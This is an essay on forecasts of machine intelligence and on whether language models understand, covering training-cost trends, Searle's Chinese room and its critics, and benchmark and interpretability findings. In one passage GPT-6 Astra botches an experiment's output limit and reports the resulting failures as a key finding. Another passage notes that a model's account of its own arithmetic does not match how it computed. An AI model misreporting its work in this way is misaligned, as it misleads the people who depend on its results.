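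The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much methods alone can speed up training. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed loss, starting from a design with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. By April 2026 AI agents had set four of the records, and METR published a note that month on how much people and agents had each contributed.

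Customers see the combined effect in prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. By their figures, the cost fell six times faster than the price of computing, so most of the drop must have come from something other than cheaper chips. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay for, and that companies can charge extra for a new level of ability until competitors catch up.

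These price falls are a problem for the fourth premise. A forecaster who assumes a fixed hardware requirement and predicts when it will become affordable will pick too late a date, because the requirement is shrinking too.

### From 2024 to the end of 2026

For a while the biggest models stopped getting bigger. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described how companies kept releasing small and medium-sized models that did as well as their own earlier large ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, outperformed the company's previous top model on several tests at a fifth of the price. A larger model may still have contributed to Sonnet's performance. According to one industry analysis, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to produce training data for Sonnet.

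GPT-5 followed in 2025 and used less computation in pretraining than the model before it. If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations: OpenAI did not have enough chips to devote to a single training run for months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into ability.

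The main one was reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering. Its effect hardly shows up in the loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported a comparison by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining effort, had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Pachocki had proposed using loss to set limits on development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, therefore considers loss an excellent research tool but an inadequate basis for such limits.

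Then pretraining sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Ajeya Cotra had earlier built the forecast on biological anchors, but this analysis did not rely on a comparison with the brain.

There are several explanations for the break. Pachocki attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, though he said AI had helped design the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) made a similar case from public information, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed ideas and unused computing power all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As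 Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. For instance, the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures account for that.

Broader measures of ability have not shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If that is right, a better base model may not score proportionately higher, because its score also depends on how well it uses the extra length to reason.

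OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single chat thread. No model is yet ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but one that solves open mathematical problems would surely have counted as the "really useful" artificial brain he forecast in 1958.

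Nobody outside the companies can say how many parameters these systems have, but Kaplan gave a clue. According to IT之家, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. At six operations per parameter per token, a network that used 10^14 parameters for every token could have read at most

10^26 / (6 × 10^14) ≈ 170 billion tokens

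on that budget, little more than half of what GPT-3 read in 2020. Anthropic would have had no reason to train a model so badly. A mixture-of-experts model could store more parameters than it uses at any one time, so this doesn't strictly rule out a count as high as the brain's. It does make it very likely that these models use far fewer parameters for each token than a brain has synapses.

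## Whether today's systems understand

People disagree about whether even language models that solve open mathematical problems understand anything, partly because the word has several senses.

With lemons as the example, a system shows correct use in new cases if it can answer questions that are new to it, such as whether lemon juice would remove limescale from a kettle. It has an internal model of the subject if parts of it represent lemons, acid and limescale and affect one another roughly as the real things do. It has a link to the world if it can find a lemon in a fruit bowl and squeeze it. A person has conscious grasp when they taste the juice or see why the kettle comes clean.

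A system can have one of these without the others. A chemist who has never seen a lemon may know how its juice removes limescale from a kettle, and a sorting machine can pick out lemons without any information about their chemistry. The working definition of understanding requires correct use and probably some kind of internal model, but not a body or consciousness.

### Good's two accounts

Good's 1959 test for an automaton, adequate symbolising or classification, is easy to pass. A language model passes because it gives related words similar lists of numbers, but a decent spam filter would pass too. Language models are also very good at putting things into words, which Good thought mattered most in people. A model can explain the breast-stroke, which Good's schoolmate could not, even though it has never swum. This is a good reason to want a stricter test.

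In 1965 Good tried to work out what it would be for a statement to mean something to a machine. Outward behaviour was not enough for him, because a designer needs to know how the machine represents meaning inside. His answer was that a statement's meaning lies in its tendency to affect later thoughts. In his theory, each conscious thought corresponds to one of Hebb's cell assemblies. Let A be an assembly that might come next. Given the subject's earlier thoughts and frame of mind, the meaning of the statement is the value, for every possible A, of

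log [ P(A, if told the statement) / P(A, if told it is false) ]

A large positive value means the statement makes the thought A much more likely. Denying the statement gives the same values with the opposite sign. Good compared the statement with its denial rather than with silence, because otherwise the statement would have no meaning for anyone who already believed it.

This is easy to calculate for a language model if the next token is used in place of the next assembly. Suppose a model continuing the words "We land in" gives "Paris" a probability of 45% after reading that the travellers are flying to France, and 1% after reading that they are not. With natural logarithms, the value for "Paris" is ln(0.45 / 0.01), or about 3.8.

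On this account, statements have meaning for language models. But a signal that the room is cold also has meaning for a thermostat, because it very reliably affects what the thermostat does next. Good thought that people also had to recognise that a statement had influenced their thinking in roughly the way the speaker intended before they could feel that they had understood it.

Good also concluded that a machine would have to represent what different wordings of an idea have in common, simply to save space, so a designer should find such representations inside it. If people can word each idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored links between wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for every one it would need between ideas.

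In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to a particular concept. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, and others then selected the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so size seems to have helped.

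### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program understands anything merely by running, however good its answers are. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program can answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this.

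Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside send in Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to send back, recognising them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the writing consists of stories and questions about them, and his replies are the answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell him from a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

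He later put the argument more formally. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the steps:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They deal with symbols only by their form.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore no program is enough to produce a mind.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, which the room is meant to support. One common objection is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He replied to the suggestion that a subsystem in him would understand it by saying that the subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle"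 comes before "squoggle squoggle".

That reply assumes that he would notice if something in him understood Chinese, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. It also requires a lot of imagination. The Chinese model Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A man who did one of these operations every second would need about 2,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about whether such a process understands anything are weak evidence. Searle could answer that doing the arithmetic faster would not add any understanding, and he may be right, but the thought experiment alone can't establish that.

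Searle's Chinese room argument is about whether anything has meaning for the machine itself. It assumes that the man in the room answers perfectly, so better test scores can't refute it.

### Water pipes and a dark room

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that would simulate the firing of neurons, synapse by synapse, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who was reading the stories and answering the questions. They argued that anyone who denied that such a machine understood Chinese would also have to deny that the speaker did. The machine would more than meet the forecast's condition, because it would have a counterpart for every synapse and also reproduce the brain's wiring and timing. No brain simulation has come close to this.

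Searle imagined replacing the computer with water pipes, where each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book that tells him which valves to turn, and the pipes produce answers in Chinese. Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of neurons firing but leave out what he thought mattered, the power of real neurons to cause thoughts that are about something. He compared this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which nobody expects to get them wet.

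On this view, the 1960s forecasters were counting the wrong thing, and no number of simulated parts would produce understanding. Searle did think, however, that a manufactured nervous system would understand if it was sufficiently like a human one, and that a different chemistry might work too, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He called this an empirical question. But he never specified which properties of neurons produce understanding, so nobody knows how to check whether a silicon chip has them.

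The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to John Searle in *Could a Machine Think?*, a 1990 article in Scientific American, with a made-up argument of the same form as his. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces are not luminance and are not enough to produce it. Its conclusion is that light can't consist of electricity and magnetism. As supposed proof, a man waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, and the room stays dark.

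The conclusion is false, because light is an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce such waves, but they are too weak and their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. If the man waves the magnet three times a second, the frequency of visible light is more than a hundred trillion times higher. The Churchlands concluded that the Chinese room may mislead people in the same way, and that Searle had assumed step 3 without showing it.

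Their example removes a reason for thinking that programs can't understand, but it does not show that any program can. Physicists had a theory of light that explained why the room looked dark, but nobody has a comparable theory of understanding that would predict which machines understand.

Searle had also imagined a gymnasium full of people who each did a small part of the work of a brain-like network. The Churchlands calculated that matching a brain with 10^11 neurons and at least 1,000 connections for each would take 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a group, with every pathway copied from a human brain, might form a working brain, though a slow and very odd one. The strict version of the forecast required only the right number of connections, not the right pathways as well. The Churchlands also agreed with Searle that passing the Turing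 test isn't enough, because it matters what happens inside the machine.

### Correct use, and where it fails

The best evidence for correct use in new cases comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. It could hardly have done so by repeating answers from its training text.

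Other tests have found gaps that would be strange in a person. Exams work on people because somebody who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the same is true of seven language models, using 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to supply a word that rhymed.

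The researchers called this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They also tried a longer exam, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They then counted the concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. This is harsh, since a model that is right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The more lasting result is that a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person.

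Much stronger models still have trouble with work that nobody has turned into a test. Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's tasks, such as planning a study or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

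GPT-6 Astra could surely have explained what an output limit is and why it might cut off an answer, but it failed to apply that knowledge to its own results, much as GPT-4o failed with the rhyme. People make this mistake too, and a single case can't show how often the model makes it.

Newer models did better, but in November Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

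Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tests invention. They asked models to find a new way of training AI, and compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of that technique's gains. Most people would also fail this test, so it is better evidence about originality than about understanding.

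Current models therefore understand many things in the sense that they can use them correctly, including some that are new to them. They are least reliable at judging for themselves what is important. Epoch already delegates basic charts, one of its simpler jobs, to AI because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

### What researchers find inside a model

A model could answer correctly by recalling sentences or by working the answer out from what it represents about the subject. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which it was doing. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". Before it answered, features for Texas became active, although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers replaced this activity with activity for California, the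 model answered "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than a correct answer, because changing one part of the representation changed the result as it should. It is also a version of Good's test for meaning, applied to the internal states he cared about.

The team also studied addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Some of the same features became active when the model had to work out the year a particular volume of a scientific journal appeared. The model had learned something about numbers that it could use outside arithmetic exercises.

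But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The explanation and the calculation came from largely separate processes, so a model's account of itself is poor evidence of whether it understands. The research method also has limits, as it gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

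In other cases a network has made excellent predictions without finding the principle behind them. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of about 100 million parameters on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The right formula was Newton's law, but they got formulas that made no physical sense and that varied between samples of solar systems.

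The network had learned to predict orbits accurately, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity, which explains them. It was small and was trained only on orbits, so a large language model might do better. The two studies suggest that trained networks build real internal models of some subjects and rely on narrower rules of thumb for others. Users usually can't tell from the answers alone which of these a network is using.

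### A body and a situation

Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem started earlier, because a computer has no body and is never in a situation. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he discussed someone betting on a horse race, who would normally consider the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. But on a particular day, the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner may decide the race. A rule-based program would need a rule for deciding which facts were relevant, another for when to apply that rule, and so on without end. He argued that people avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things stand out.

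Language models have weakened part of Dreyfus's case. They don't follow a list of explicit rules, and they are good at picking out what matters in a page of text. They may have acquired this skill from the writings of people who, unlike the models, have bodies and needs. But Dreyfus might have pointed to Epoch's research tasks, where models had difficulty deciding which findings were important.

Good thought that for human beings meaning concerns the outside world, or an imaginary one, but he recommended a robot body only as an aid to teaching. He also expected that most of the struggle would be to build a machine as intelligent as an ape. Language models have reversed this order, since they could write essays long before they could clear a table.

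Researchers can now test what a model trained mainly on text and images can do with a body. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times before being tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

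All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra also played a toy piano and used an abacus without a mistake, and it succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers told them it was fragile.

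When a model can define "fragile" but then breaks a dish, the cause may be poor control of its robotic hands rather than another case of potemkin understanding. In a test with real robot arms, engineers improved the software through which Astra controlled them but did not change the model. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five attempts out of ten to all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

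Results also vary considerably from one robot to another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, although it had never explicitly trained on some of the types of task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing a machine learns without a body can help it control one. The failures at grasping fit Dreyfus's view better, since people learn to hold things through physical practice.

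Some models are now linked to the world through perception and action, though much less richly than a small child is. Searle would not have accepted even a perfect robot as evidence of understanding. If the man in the room received camera images as more Chinese symbols, and his replies moved a robot's arms, he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

### Conscious grasp

The evidence is weakest on whether any of these systems consciously experiences what it works on. Critics told Searle that he knew other people understood things only from their behaviour, so he should judge machines the same way. He replied that he was asking what people mean when they say someone has a mind, not how they know it. He accepted that dogs and apes have minds, partly because of how they behave and partly because their bodies are made of similar material to ours. He would have said the same of a convincing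 robot until he learned that it was running a program.

In 1959, Good listed the ability to feel pain and pleasure among the features of the cortex that a designer might or might not need to copy. In 1965, he wondered whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons.

A model's statements about its experiences are weak evidence that it has any, because it has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of experience and could produce similar ones either way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tried to get around this by inserting the pattern of activity for a concept into a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, so it has some access to its internal states, but not reliably. A machine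 could have such access without any experience, much as a car can report that its oil is low.

A perfect copy of a brain would not settle the question either. If every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain were simulated exactly, the copy would insist that it understood Chinese, as the speaker would. The Churchlands would probably be inclined to believe it, but Searle would not.
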